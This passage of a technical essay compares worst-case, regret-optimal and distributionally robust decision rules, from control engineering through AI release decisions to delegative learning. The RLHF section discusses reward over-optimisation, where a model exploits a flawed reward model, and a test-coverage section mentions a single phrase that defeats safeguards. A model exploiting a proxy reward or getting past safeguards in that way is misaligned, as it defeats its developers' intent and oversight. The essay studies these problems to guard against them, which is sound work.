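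The result is a mathematical certificate that holds for random gusts, steady wind and an opponent who knows the controller and plans the most damaging sequence. It limits only the ratio of cost to disturbance energy, so anyone who wants a cap on the cost itself must separately argue that the energy stays below some figure. In its basic form, the certificate also assumes that the designer knows the plant and the cost weights exactly, so it does not cover errors in the plant model, which were Doyle's concern. To cover those, engineers give each uncertain parameter a range and require the bound to hold throughout it.

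### One correction, three answers

A single correction is enough to show how the three rules differ. Suppose an engineer must commit to a correction a before a disturbance w arrives, knowing only that w will be between 0 and 1. The cost is

(w − a)² + a²,

where the first term penalises the remaining error and the second the effort. Someone who knew w in advance would choose a = w/2 and pay w²/2. Subtracting this from the cost leaves a regret of 2(a − w/2)².

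The worst-case rule gives a = 0.5, which costs 0.5 at both extremes, w = 0 and w = 1. Minimax regret gives a = 0.25, because the ideal correction lies between 0 and 0.5 and the midpoint is never more than 0.25 away from it. To minimise expected cost, the engineer needs the mean of w. If w is 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, the mean is 0.1 and the best correction is 0.05.

| Rule | Correction | Largest cost | Largest regret | Expected cost |
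|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.05 | 0.905 | 0.405 | 0.095 |
| Minimax regret | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.175 |
| Worst case | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The worst-case correction is ideal if w = 1, when even perfect foresight would cost 0.5. It also costs 0.5 when w = 0 and no correction was necessary. If the mean is 0.1, as the expected-cost rule assumes, the minimax-regret correction of a = 0.25 costs nearly twice as much on average as that rule. But if the mean is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.75, a = 0.25 has the lowest expected cost of the three corrections.

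The worst-case and minimax-regret corrections both depend on the upper limit of 1. If w could reach 2, they would double to 1 and 0.5, while the expected-cost correction would stay at 0.05 as long as the mean of w did not change. If w had no upper limit, neither the worst-case rule nor minimax regret would give a correction.

### Competing with a clairvoyant

A real controller makes thousands of corrections and can react to the disturbances it has already measured. Babak Hassibi, Oron Sabag, Gautam Goel and colleagues have extended minimax regret to this setting, under the name regret-optimal control. Sabag, Lale and colleagues (2021), in *Regret-Optimal LQR Control*, define the regret of a controller as

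max over w of [cost of the controller − cost of the clairvoyant controller],

where w ranges over disturbances with a total energy of at most 1. The clairvoyant controller has the whole sequence of disturbances in advance. Nobody could build one, but if the plant is linear and known, and the controller can measure the disturbances as they happen, there is a formula for what the clairvoyant would do. It also has the lowest cost for every sequence, so there is no dispute about what to compare with.

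This benchmark is more demanding than the one in online learning, the best fixed choice in hindsight. If the weather alternates between random gusts and long, damaging swells, every fixed controller does badly in one period or the other, so a controller can match the best of them and still do badly.

The clairvoyant's correction at any moment depends partly on past disturbances and partly on future ones. The average-case controller keeps only the part that depends on past disturbances. Sabag and colleagues add to that controller the closest approximation of the missing part that uses only past disturbances. Zeev Nehari studied this approximation problem in 1957.

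A regret certificate resembles the H-infinity one. It proves that, for every disturbance,

cost < clairvoyant's cost + γ² × energy.

A regret bound allows larger losses from disturbances that would cause large losses under any controller than from those a good controller could handle with little loss. Goel and Hassibi show that a change of variables turns the regret problem into an H-infinity problem with twice as many variables, so in this setting a regret bound is about as easy to prove as a worst-case bound.

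Regret here measures how much performance a controller loses by not knowing the future, and better sensors can reduce that loss. Some wind turbines use lasers to measure the wind before it arrives, and some cars scan the road ahead to adjust their suspension. *Regret of H∞ Preview Controllers* (Liu and Seiler, 2026) proves that the lowest achievable regret falls to zero as this kind of preview gets longer.

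### Results in simulation

Sabag and colleagues compared the designs on standard models of real machines. *Optimal Competitive-Ratio Control* (Sabag, Lale and Hassibi, 2022) added a controller that minimises the ratio of its cost to the clairvoyant controller's, rather than the difference between them. The table gives the results for a helicopter. Average cost assumes random noise, while peak cost and regret are the largest values per unit of disturbance energy.

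| Controller | Average cost | Peak cost | Regret | Largest ratio to clairvoyant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clairvoyant | 0.40 | 89.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Average-case | 1.09 | 311 | 221 | 3.46 |
| H-infinity | 131 | 131 | 131 | 119,000 |
| Regret-optimal | 71.9 | 161 | 72.3 | 64,000 |
| Ratio-optimal | 1.15 | 279 | 189 | 3.13 |

Sabag and colleagues say that the regret-optimal controller generally comes close to the best on both average and peak cost. That holds for one of their aircraft models, where its average cost was 17% above the average-case controller's and its peak cost 4% above the H-infinity controller's, but not for the helicopter, where its average cost was 66 times the lowest. A regret bound limits the extra cost in absolute terms, so the ratio can be large when the lowest cost is small. For the helicopter, the extra cost was 72 on top of an average of about 1.

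The ratio controller avoids this, but its peak cost is 279. The correction example shows why ratios and differences lead to such different designs. When w = 0, the clairvoyant's cost is zero, so any nonzero correction makes the ratio infinite. Only a = 0 keeps the ratio finite. Its cost is never more than twice the clairvoyant's, but its largest regret is 0.5, four times the minimum.

In another aircraft model from the 2022 paper, unavoidable cost drives the worst-case design. The clairvoyant and H-infinity controllers both have a peak cost of 82,900, so even perfect foresight would not lower the cost at the worst disturbance. Holding the peak to that level gives the H-infinity controller an average cost of 82,900 as well, about 30 times that of the average-case controller.

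Simulations over time show a similar pattern. On a Boeing 747 model, the average-case controller had the lowest loss under random noise, the regret-optimal one when a small steady push was added, and the H-infinity one when the push was stronger. In the first and third runs, the regret-optimal controller's loss was close to the lowest. In Goel and Hassibi's tests on an inverted pendulum, the average-case controller again had the lowest loss under random noise. The regret-optimal controller's loss was about a tenth of the H-infinity controller's when the disturbance was a sawtooth wave, and about a hundredth when it was a sine wave.

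These tests all use machines that obey smooth equations. Polatov and Sabag (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Control for Finite-State Systems*, studied a shop that must order stock before it knows demand. Their benchmark policy is given demand only a few periods in advance. The table gives the total cost of a regret policy whose benchmark is given demand two periods in advance, when demand switches at random between a lower and a higher rate.

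| Average demand per period | Worst-case policy | Best average-case policy | Regret policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 7 | 57.5 | 19.0 | 39.9 |
| 8 or 11 | 51.4 | 45.2 | 38.5 |
| 16 or 19 | 72.2 | 113.0 | 82.0 |

The regret policy does best only in the middle row, where the average-case policies were at a disadvantage because they assumed demand of 2 or 5 per period, which was too low. A planner who knew the true pattern could do at least as well on average as any policy in the table. The regret policy is best seen as insurance against being wrong about demand. It costs about twice as much as the average-case policy in the first row, but more than a quarter less in the last.

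### When the plant is uncertain too

The regret results above all assume that the designer knows the plant. Liu and Seiler (2025), in *Robust Regret Control with Uncertainty-Dependent Baseline*, drop this assumption and compare the controller with a clairvoyant that knows both the disturbance and the true plant. Their example has a single variable:

xₜ₊₁ = (0.5 + 0.9δ) xₜ + 5wₜ + uₜ,

where δ is an unknown constant between −1 and 1. If δ is above about 0.56, the plant is unstable without control.

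A controller designed for δ = 0 achieves a regret level γ of 0.94 when δ is 0, but its regret rises sharply at other values. A second controller, designed for the whole range of δ, has a level of 3.15 against a clairvoyant that knows the disturbance but plans for δ = 0. A third has a level of 3.75 against the clairvoyant that knows the true δ. The third controller's level is higher because its benchmark is harder to match. Measured against that same benchmark, it does better than the second, especially when δ is far from 0. A controller can therefore have a low regret level because its benchmark is easy to match, even if the controller isn't good.

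The bound of 3.75 also turned out to be slightly wrong. Liu and Seiler had to approximate a complicated function of δ with a straight line, and the actual regret exceeds the bound near δ = 1. This is the edge of the range, where a safety engineer would most want to rely on the bound. They suggest using a more accurate approximation.

Other researchers have chosen different benchmarks or different unknowns. *Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets* (2026) uses as its benchmark a controller that is given the plant's behavior but not future disturbances, so regret measures only the performance lost by having to learn how the plant behaves. *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025) limits the highest expected regret over a set of probability distributions.

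### Could a language model have such a certificate?

These certificates require a model of the plant, a limit on the disturbance and a computable clairvoyant benchmark. A language model deployment as a whole seems to have none of these in a usable form.

The developer has an exact description of one component, the model, because anyone with its weights can run it on any input. But the plant also includes the users, the people who try to misuse the model and the institutions that would contain or worsen the damage. No known equation predicts how many people will act on a dangerous answer, or what happens when they do. Control engineers give uncertain parameters a range, but this helps only when they know which parameters matter.

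The model is also harder to analyze than a linear plant. In a linear plant, a small change in the disturbance has a proportionate effect, so one calculation can cover infinitely many disturbances. A few changed words can make a language model answer a request it had refused, so its response to one prompt guarantees little about similar prompts, and tests can cover only a sample of them. Polatov and Sabag's method works without a linear plant but requires a complete list of the plant's possible conditions. Their shop example has 40 stock levels and 24 levels of demand. A benchmark that covers the next two periods requires a table of 921,600 entries, and one that covers three requires 22 million, which is still far fewer than the number of possible conversations with a language model.

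A developer can limit the length of prompts and the number of queries per user, but these limits cap the amount of text, not the harm it can do. Dividing cost by energy makes sense for an aircraft because a gust with twice the energy can do about twice the damage. A short prompt to a language model may extract something far more dangerous than a long one, so a similar ratio would mean very little. The adversarial side of H-infinity control fits language models better because its certificates hold against an opponent who has studied the controller, and developers of public models face such opponents.

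The benchmark is the hardest part of a regret target to apply to AI. An engineer can replay the same gusts with a different controller, but a developer who stages a release never finds out what the same attackers would have done after a full release.

Who has access to a model affects what its developer learns about misuse. Goel and Hassibi (2020), in *Regret-optimal measurement-feedback control*, study a similar situation, in which a controller has only noisy measurements that its own corrections affect. They prove that no clairvoyant controller has the lowest cost in every case in this situation. Their benchmark is the one with the lowest average cost, and they note that a more pessimistic choice was possible. If the benchmark has to be chosen even for a linear system with known equations, a developer cannot expect "the best action in hindsight" to have only one possible meaning.

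Smaller parts of a deployment come closer to meeting the conditions. Suppose a team reviews conversations that an automatic filter has flagged. The plant is the queue, and usage limits cap the number of new cases per day. The team can work out from past arrivals what the ideal staffing would have been, as long as staffing does not affect how many cases arrive. This is close to the shop's ordering problem, and a regret bound is realistic. But the bound would apply to delays in review, not to the harm that the filter misses.

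Doyle's warning does not depend on any of the three conditions. He concluded that LQG designers have to test the margins of each design. A developer who relies on expected loss can likewise test how far an estimate could be off before the best choice changes. In the release example, a developer who estimates the probability of the severe state at 4% would choose full release, but staged release is better if that estimate is even half a percentage point too low.

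## What lies between trusting one probability estimate and assuming the worst?

A developer who puts the probability of the severe state at 3% may be wrong by a little or a lot. Minimising expected loss relies on that estimate completely, while the worst-case rule ignores it. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) uses the estimate but allows for errors up to a chosen size.

### From one distribution to all of them

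Like Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, DRO picks the action whose highest expected loss is lowest, over all the distributions that the decision maker is unwilling to rule out. Researchers call this set the ambiguity set, written 𝒫 below. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock to order when one knows only the mean and variance of demand. DRO guards against choosing an action whose losses the estimated distribution understates, which often happens when one minimizes expected loss under that estimate alone.

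Suppose the true probability of the severe state lies within r of the developer's 3%. The highest expected loss is then 10 for withholding, 4 + 11(0.03 + r) for staged release and 100(0.03 + r) for full release. At r = 0, the set contains only the developer's estimate, so full release is best, as it is under expected loss. Staged release becomes best once r exceeds about 1.5 percentage points, and withholding becomes best once r exceeds about 51.5. When the set contains every distribution, DRO is the same as the worst-case rule.

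### Moments, divergences and distances

With more than two states, there are many ways to define the set. A moment set holds every distribution with a given mean, or a given mean and variance. If a developer knows only that harm averages 1 unit a month, the set includes both 1 unit every month and 100 units in one month out of a hundred, with none in the other 99. Kuhn and colleagues point out that moment sets always include some implausible distributions that plentiful data could rule out.

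The main alternative is to start from a reference distribution, usually the observed data, and include every distribution within some radius of it. One way to measure that distance is with a divergence, which depends on how much the probability of each outcome has changed in relative terms. Under the best-known divergence, Kullback–Leibler (KL), an outcome that never occurred in the data keeps a probability of zero however large the radius.

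The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another, as if each were a pile of sand. In its simplest version, moving a tenth of the sand by 5 units gives a distance of 0.5. The set can therefore cover outcomes that never occurred, if they are close to ones that did. But someone has to choose how to measure closeness. Newspaper sales can be compared by number of copies, but there is no obvious measure for prompts to a language model, where changing a few words can change the effect.

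*Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) uses a Wasserstein set to place a delivery hub, where the loss is the squared distance to each customer. At a radius of zero, the hub goes to the average estimated location. At a large enough radius, the set contains every distribution of customers over the region, and the hub goes to the region's centre regardless of the data on where people live.

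Even a small radius around the probability estimate gives a high worst-case cost if the region is large, because a few customers might live at its far edge. A rare catastrophe has the same effect on the decision to release an AI system, because a small change in the catastrophe's probability greatly changes the expected loss.

### How large a radius do the data justify?

Statistics can supply a radius when the only problem is a limited sample. Kurtz and van Parys give the standard result for estimating a mean from N independent observations:

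probability that the estimate is off by more than γ ≤ 2 exp(−Nγ² / 2σ²),

where σ limits how widely the observations spread. To be wrong with probability at most δ, one sets γ = σ√(2 ln(2/δ) / N). If every loss lies between 0 and 100, σ is at most 50, so 10,000 observations give a radius of about 1.4 at 95% confidence. Halving the radius takes four times as many observations.

A finite-sample guarantee for DRO works the same way. In at least 95% of samples, the set contains the true distribution. When it does, the true expected loss of every action is at most that action's highest expected loss under any distribution in the set. This holds even for an action chosen after looking at the data, which makes the guarantee useful for a safety target.

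The guarantee requires observations from the same distribution as future cases. It also requires a provable error bound, which many modern predictors lack. Kurtz and van Parys call a prediction "wild" if it is usually accurate but its only provable error bound is enormous. A set wide enough to account for that bound is too wide to help with the decision.

### Conditional value at risk

One ambiguity set has a particularly simple meaning. Start from a distribution p and allow any distribution q in which no outcome is more than k times as likely:

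q(s) ≤ k · p(s) for every s.

The expected loss is highest when the worst outcome gets as much probability as the limit allows, then the next worst, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the loss is 0 in 90% of cases, 10 in 9% and 1,000 in 1%, which gives an expected loss of 10.9. With k = 5, the loss of 1,000 gets a probability of 5%, the loss of 10 gets 45% and the loss of 0 gets the remaining 50%, which raises the expected loss to 54.5.

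Each case that received probability got five times its original share, so together these cases originally made up the worst fifth of the distribution. The highest expected loss is therefore the average loss over the worst 1/k of cases, which financial regulators and investors call conditional value at risk (CVaR). At k = 1, CVaR equals expected loss. At k = 100, it equals the worst-case loss of 1,000, because the worst 1% of cases all lose that much.

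CVaR is also easy to compute, as the smallest value over t of

t + k · E_p[max(L − t, 0)],

where L is the loss and E_p is the average under p.

Kuhn and colleagues describe a more general link between risk measures and sets of distributions. In 1999, Philippe Artzner and colleagues set out axioms for "coherent" measures of risk. Under a mild technical condition, every such measure is the highest expected loss over some set of distributions. Anyone who adopts one of these measures has therefore chosen an ambiguity set, at least implicitly.

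### From tests to use

The same limit on probabilities gives a bound for a model whose users differ from its testers. Let f(x) be the chance that the model fails on input x, p(x) the share of tests with that input and q(x) its share in use. If no input is more than 50 times as common in use as in tests, then

Σₓ q(x) f(x) ≤ 50 · Σₓ p(x) f(x).

A failure rate of 0.01% in tests therefore becomes at most 0.5% in use. At 100 million requests a day, that means up to 500,000 failures instead of 10,000. The rate reaches this limit if every input that causes failures becomes 50 times as common, which is roughly what attackers try to do.

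Test design can justify a factor of 50 for broad categories of input. If requests for help with weapons make up 2% of the tests, their share can rise at most 50-fold, because it cannot exceed 100%. Giving dangerous categories a larger share of the tests lowers the factor. But attackers also choose what to send within a category. A single phrase that defeats the safeguards might appear once in a million tests and then, after someone posts it online, in a large share of all dangerous requests, so the category's factor would not hold for that phrase.

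Under the condition, an input that never appears in the tests never appears in use either. Such a bound is therefore more credible for ordinary users, whose requests change gradually, than for people who search for new ones. It also assumes that the model fails on a given input as often in use as in tests, and that the 0.01% figure is correct.

### Regret over a set of distributions

DRO shares a weakness with the worst-case rule, which is that losses no action can avoid may drive the choice. Distributionally robust regret optimisation subtracts a benchmark first. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, distinguish two versions. *Ex-post* regret compares an action with the best one for the state that actually occurs, and the decision maker minimises the highest average of this gap over the set. *Ex-ante* regret uses a weaker benchmark,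 the best action for someone who knows the true probabilities but not the state:

minₐ max_{P in 𝒫} { E_P[L(a, s)] − min_b E_P[L(b, s)] }.

The difference can change a release decision. Suppose the severe state has a probability between 1% and 5%.

| Action | Highest expected loss | Highest ex-post regret | Highest ex-ante regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 10 | 9.9 | 9 |
| Staged release | 4.55 | 4.05 | 3.11 |
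| Full release | 5 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

DRO and ex-post regret both favour staged release, while ex-ante regret favours full release. Staged release is better than full release by only 0.45 at a probability of 5%, but worse by 3.11 at 1%. If the set includes every distribution, both versions of regret become ordinary maximum regret, and staged release has the lowest value, 5.

An ex-ante regret cap of 1 would allow only full release, the option that loses 100 in the severe state. Such a cap tests whether the developer would have decided differently with better knowledge of the odds, and it does not limit harm.

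Fiechtner and Blanchet compare the policies for a seller who buys newspapers at 0.1 and sells them at 2. They drew 1,000 demand figures from a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and used a Wasserstein radius of 10. The table shows expected profits under the least and most favourable distributions in the set.

| Policy | Copies ordered | Lowest profit | Highest profit | Highest ex-ante regret |
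|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected loss on the sample | 116.60 | 167.36 | 206.07 | 6.04 |
| DRO | 111.54 | 167.57 | 204.53 | 8.79 |
| Regret | 125.48 | 166.55 | 206.39 | 3.07 |

DRO raises the lowest profit by only 0.21 compared with trusting the sample, and has the highest regret of the three. The regret policy's lowest profit is 1.02 below DRO's, or about 0.6%, but its regret is almost two thirds lower. It orders more because an unsold copy costs 0.1 while a missed sale costs 1.9.

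Kurtz and van Parys consider this a defect. The regret policy protects the seller less against the worst distribution than trusting the sample does, which seems odd for a method meant to add caution. Fiechtner and Blanchet reply that the right response to uncertainty depends on which mistake is worse, and that when newspapers cost more, the regret policy can become more cautious as the radius grows. Their reply is fair for newspapers, but in a release decision it means that wider uncertainty can become a reason to act more boldly if the developer enters large enough benefits in the loss table.

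Minimizing worst-case regret often leads to almost the same action as trusting the estimate. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that when the loss is smooth and one action is clearly best for the sample, a small radius barely moves the regret-optimal action, whereas DRO typically moves in proportion to the radius. The earlier correction problem, with loss (w − a)² + a², illustrates this. If w has mean μ, the best correction is μ/2, and the ex-ante regret of any other correction a is 2(a − μ/2)². Worst-case regret is therefore smallest when a is half the midpoint of the possible means. When the set allows means equally far above and below the estimate, that midpoint is the estimate, so the engineer keeps the original correction at every radius.

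In other problems, DRO does much worse than regret methods. In *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, Nietert and Kuhn (2026) study a predictor that estimates m quantities from measured features, when the data in use may differ from the training data by a Wasserstein distance of ε. The lowest achievable regret is proportional to κε², where κ measures how sensitive the problem is to such changes. Minimising the largest regret achieves this rate, as does a simpler method that penalises large coefficients.

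When there are m quantities to predict and at least as many features, DRO's regret can be larger by a factor of about √m. For 100 quantities, that is roughly tenfold, up to a constant. This happens because noise that no predictor can remove cancels out of regret but still influences which predictor DRO selects. When there are only a few quantities to predict, DRO achieves the best rate too. Ordinary least squares, which ignores the possible shift, has no limit on its regret.

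Control engineers have combined the same ideas with the clairvoyant benchmark. Kargin, Hajar and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret-Optimal Control in the Infinite-Horizon*, design controllers for a Wasserstein set of disturbance distributions. When the set's radius is zero, the result is the average-case controller, and as the radius grows, it approaches the regret-optimal one. *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* bounds the errors in the mean and covariance of the disturbances separately, so an engineer can trust one estimate more than the other.

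Repeated decisions also change the result for smooth losses. According to Fiechtner and Blanchet's summary, *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal LQR with Common Stage-Law Ambiguity* (2026) shows that trusting the sample may no longer be optimal when a controller acts more than once, because the controller can learn about the unknown distribution as it acts.

### Training a language model on an imperfect reward

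The most direct application to AI so far is in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The score is only a proxy for what people want. In 2023 Leo Gao and colleagues showed that as training continues, the proxy score keeps rising while a more reliable "gold" score rises and then falls. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation.

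Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that the reward model's scores may be wrong, but that for each prompt the errors across all possible responses add up to at most δ. They look for the policy (the probabilities with which the language model gives each response) with the lowest maximum regret relative to the best policy for the true rewards.

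Let r̂ᵢ be the score of response i and πᵢ its probability. The largest regret of a policy is

δ + maxᵢ (r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ) − Σᵢ πᵢ r̂ᵢ.

The danger is that a high-scoring response that the model rarely gives may be even better than its score. The best policy therefore gives some probability to responses that score nearly as high as the top one. Each of these that scores above a threshold t gets probability (r̂ᵢ − t)/δ, and the top response gets the rest.

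Suppose three responses score 3, 2 and 0, and δ is 2. A model trained only on the scores always gives the first response. The regret policy has a threshold of 1.5, so it gives the first response 75% of the time and the second 25%. DRO, which maximises the lowest expected reward, gives each of the first two half the time.

| Policy | Reward if the scores are right | Reward if the first response deserves only 1 | Maximum regret |
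|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the scores | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| DRO | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks the responses correctly, even with the wrong scores, the regret policy's expected true reward is at least as high as DRO's. It is strictly higher when the two policies differ and the responses' true rewards differ. DRO spreads probability across responses to avoid depending on any one of them, whereas the regret policy keeps more of it on the highest-ranked ones.

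But the theorem assumes that the worst form of over-optimisation, in which a bad response gets the top score, does not occur. DRO does better in the table's second column, where the ranking is wrong. Wang and colleagues also derive regret bounds that do not require a correct ranking. DRO's bound depends on how much a policy uses responses that were rare in the reward model's training data. The regret method's bound depends only on how the policy's use of those responses differs from that of plausible rivals, so any use they share cancels out.

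A language model has too many possible responses to list, so the practical algorithm samples them. It builds on GRPO, a common training method that generates a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Wang and colleagues add a bonus of δσᵢ to each score, where σᵢ is largest for responses with a high r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ. They also let δ grow as the model moves away from its starting point, because the reward model becomes less reliable there.

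They tested the method on a small language model with half a billion parameters, using one reward model for training and a larger one as the gold standard. The two reward models ranked 85.7% of response pairs the same way. The table gives the highest average gold reward during training, measured as improvement over the initial model, and how far the model had moved from the initial one by then (its KL divergence). PPO is an older standard training method.

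| Training method | Peak gold reward | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, full version | 1.43 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| Regret, bonus for one response only | 1.17 | 29.1 |
| DRO | 0.79 | 33.3 |

Four other remedies for over-optimisation, including averaging five reward models, peaked between 0.87 and 1.00. DRO moved about as far from the initial model as the full regret method did, so its lower reward did not come from staying close to that model. But the simpler regret method scored below GRPO and PPO, so the full method's gain over ordinary training depends on its refinements. When Wang and colleagues used a reward model that agreed with the gold standard on 95.2% of pairs, the differences between the methods mostly disappeared.

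The experiments use another reward model as the gold standard, rather than a group of people. Wang and colleagues used it to label the 20,000 pairs that improved the training reward model, to get a first estimate of δ and to tune the other settings. A developer who had such a reliable judge for every prompt could train on it directly. The experiments are good evidence for choosing regret over DRO when a reward is informative but flawed. They do not test whether either method prevents rare, severe harm, which barely changes an average reward.

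### What can be computed

DRO is tractable for many standard problems because finding the worst distribution often reduces to a convex programme, which computers can solve reliably even when it is large. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2018) notes that linear problems remain tractable under most divergences. CVaR and many Wasserstein problems have convex forms too.

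Regret is harder to compute because the search must cover both the distributions and every alternative action that might have been best. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that just calculating an action's ex-ante regret is NP-hard for losses with several linear pieces, although DRO is tractable for the same losses. NP-hard means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They offer a convex approximation that closely matched the exact answer wherever they could compute both.

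Ex-post regret has a similar divide. *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (Bitar, 2024) studies linear costs over a Wasserstein set and finds that the highest expected regret equals the expected regret under the reference distribution plus the set's radius times the distance from the chosen action to the farthest available one. If a planner is choosing how to divide patients between two treatments, and one costs w less on average, the planner uses only that one until the radius exceeds w, then divides the patients equally. Calculating the farthest distance is NP-hard in general but easy when one can list the extreme options.

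Several useful regret problems avoid this computational difficulty. The newspaper problem has a fast algorithm, Nietert and Kuhn found a convex form for regression, and the moment-based control problem is also convex. A release decision with a handful of actions and states needs only a small table, so computing the answer is rarely the obstacle for deployment.

### Who can defend the radius?

There is a statistical justification for a radius that covers sampling error, but not for one that covers future changes in how people use a model, because the data come from before those changes. Engineers often tune the radius by cross-validation, which means holding back part of the data and seeing which radius performs best on it. The held-back data come from the same period and the same users, so this doesn't test the radius against future changes either.

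Robust methods can lose their advantage if the radius is too small or too large. Nietert and Kuhn ran their methods with radii from a tenth of the true shift to 20 times it. With a very small radius, all the robust methods performed much like ordinary least squares, and with a very large one they performed worse than it. In a safety target, the choice of radius also creates a conflict of interest, since a developer who wants to release a model benefits from a small one.

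Kurtz and van Parys propose a method that avoids choosing a radius. At every radius, it compares each action with the one DRO would pick, then chooses the action whose largest gap is smallest. In the release example, starting from an estimate of 3%, the largest gaps are 7 for withholding, 5 for staged release and 90 for full release, so the method chooses staged release. It works however wrong the estimate is, but its guarantee is relative, so it does not show that the loss stays under a cap.

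For a cap, the developer can instead report the largest error in the probability estimate that would still keep an action within the cap. Under an expected-loss cap of 8, full release passes if the severe state's probability is at most 8%, and staged release passes if it is at most about 36%. An estimate of 3% could therefore be too low by 5 percentage points for full release and by about 33 for staged release. A regulator can then ask whether the evidence rules out a larger error, which is easier to argue about than an abstract radius.

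## Can a learning system meet a regret bound when some mistakes cannot be undone?

Robust optimisation starts from a fixed body of evidence and allows for errors in it. A learning system instead gathers evidence by acting, and adjusts to the results it observes. Researchers have proved many regret bounds for such systems, and some hope to prove similar bounds for advanced AI. Nearly all existing proofs assume that the system can recover from any mistake.

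### What a √T bound allows

Cumulative regret is how much worse the learner does in total than the best fixed choice in hindsight. A regret bound is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. Many standard bounds are proportional to √T.

A regret bound must hold in every environment the learner might face, so the learner has to experiment. Suppose option A loses 0.5 per round and the learner has never tried option B. If B loses only 0.4, a learner that stays with A has a regret of 0.1T over T rounds, which is linear. So it has to try B, even though B may lose 1. If B does lose 1, trying it in 1,000 rounds out of a million adds a loss of 500, or 0.0005 per round. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) observes that most algorithms with regret bounds "essentially try all possible behaviors", which would be unacceptable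 in a surgical robot.

A √T bound allows a total regret of 1,000 over a million rounds. A learner therefore meets the bound if it chooses perfectly in 999,999 rounds and causes a disaster with a loss of 1,000 in the remaining one. Theorists usually scale losses so that the loss in any round is at most 1. If the loss in a single round can reach 1,000, the bound grows by the same factor, to a million, and allows a thousand such disasters.

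### Two doors

Some mistakes also change every later round. Suppose a learner faces two unmarked doors and cannot come back out of either. Behind one it earns 1 unit per round forever, and behind the other it earns nothing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

If the learner opens the left door with probability q and the right door otherwise, its expected regret is about qT when the left door is the trap and (1 − q)T when the right door is. The larger of these is at least T/2, so no learner can guarantee sublinear regret. If it stays in the corridor, it earns nothing and its regret is T either way. More time doesn't help, because the learner can only tell the doors apart by opening one, which it can't undo.

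Learning theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming that the learner returns to the start at regular intervals or can get from any state to any other. Another approach is to compare the learner only with the best policy starting from the state it has already reached. A learner trapped where every action is equally bad then has no further regret. A developer could therefore cause permanent damage and still meet a safety target that used this benchmark, as long as it made no mistakes afterwards.

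AI developers face choices they cannot undo. A developer can withdraw a model it runs on its own computers, but once it publishes the model's weights, it cannot recall the copies.

### Kosoy's proposal

The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy wants developers to show that an agent is safe by proving a regret bound for it. If the reward measures what people want, the bound also limits how far the agent falls short of that. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy compares such a proof to one in cryptography, because it lets people trust a list of assumptions instead of a whole system. The assumptions still need checking, since even a provably secure protocol does not protect someone whose password is easy to guess.

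Kosoy deals with traps by letting the agent delegate. *New paper* (2019), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the abstract of Kosoy's paper on "delegative reinforcement learning". At each step the agent either acts or lets an adviser act. Kosoy proves a regret bound that holds without resets, even when there are traps, provided that the adviser never enters a trap and sometimes takes the best action. In the corridor, the agent lets the adviser choose the door.

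The agent can end up doing better than its adviser, because the adviser has to take the best action only occasionally. But as Plaut and colleagues point out, the proof requires a finite number of states and a finite list of hypotheses about the world, and the bound grows in proportion to the number of states.

The assumption about the adviser is the hardest to defend for advanced AI. People avoid traps fairly well in situations they understand. But if an agent is halfway through building a reactor that its adviser does not understand, the adviser's record in familiar situations is poor evidence that the adviser's next instruction will be safe.

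One could instead give each possible world a probability and minimise expected loss, which is well defined even with traps. But Kosoy notes that even approximating the best policy is then NP-hard, including when there are only a few possible worlds and all are deterministic.

Removing the traps does not guarantee a useful bound either. Kosoy describes an agent that earns a reward only after typing a secret string of bits and must start again after each mistake. With 40 bits, it needs about 550 billion attempts on average, even though the world is simple to describe and every mistake is reversible.

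Another difficulty is that the true world may not be among the agent's hypotheses. An agent can only use hypotheses simple enough for it to compute, and the real world contains other agents at least as complex as it is. Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for this situation. It lets a hypothesis leave some probabilities unspecified. For instance, a hypothesis could state that a filter stops 90% of ordinary misuse and make no claim about determined attackers.

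Mathematically, such a hypothesis is a set Φ of all the probability distributions that agree with it. The agent judges a policy by its lowest expected reward over Φ, much as Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule uses the highest expected loss over a set. The regret of a learner is then

max_π min_{μ in Φ} E_μ[reward of π] − min_{μ in Φ} E_μ[reward of the learner].

The benchmark here is the best reward that anyone could guarantee from the partial description alone. This is easier to match than the reward of the best policy for the actual world, but if the description leaves out a lot, the guaranteed reward may be very low. In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the programme would succeed, but said most of the work remained to be done.

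### How much help is enough?

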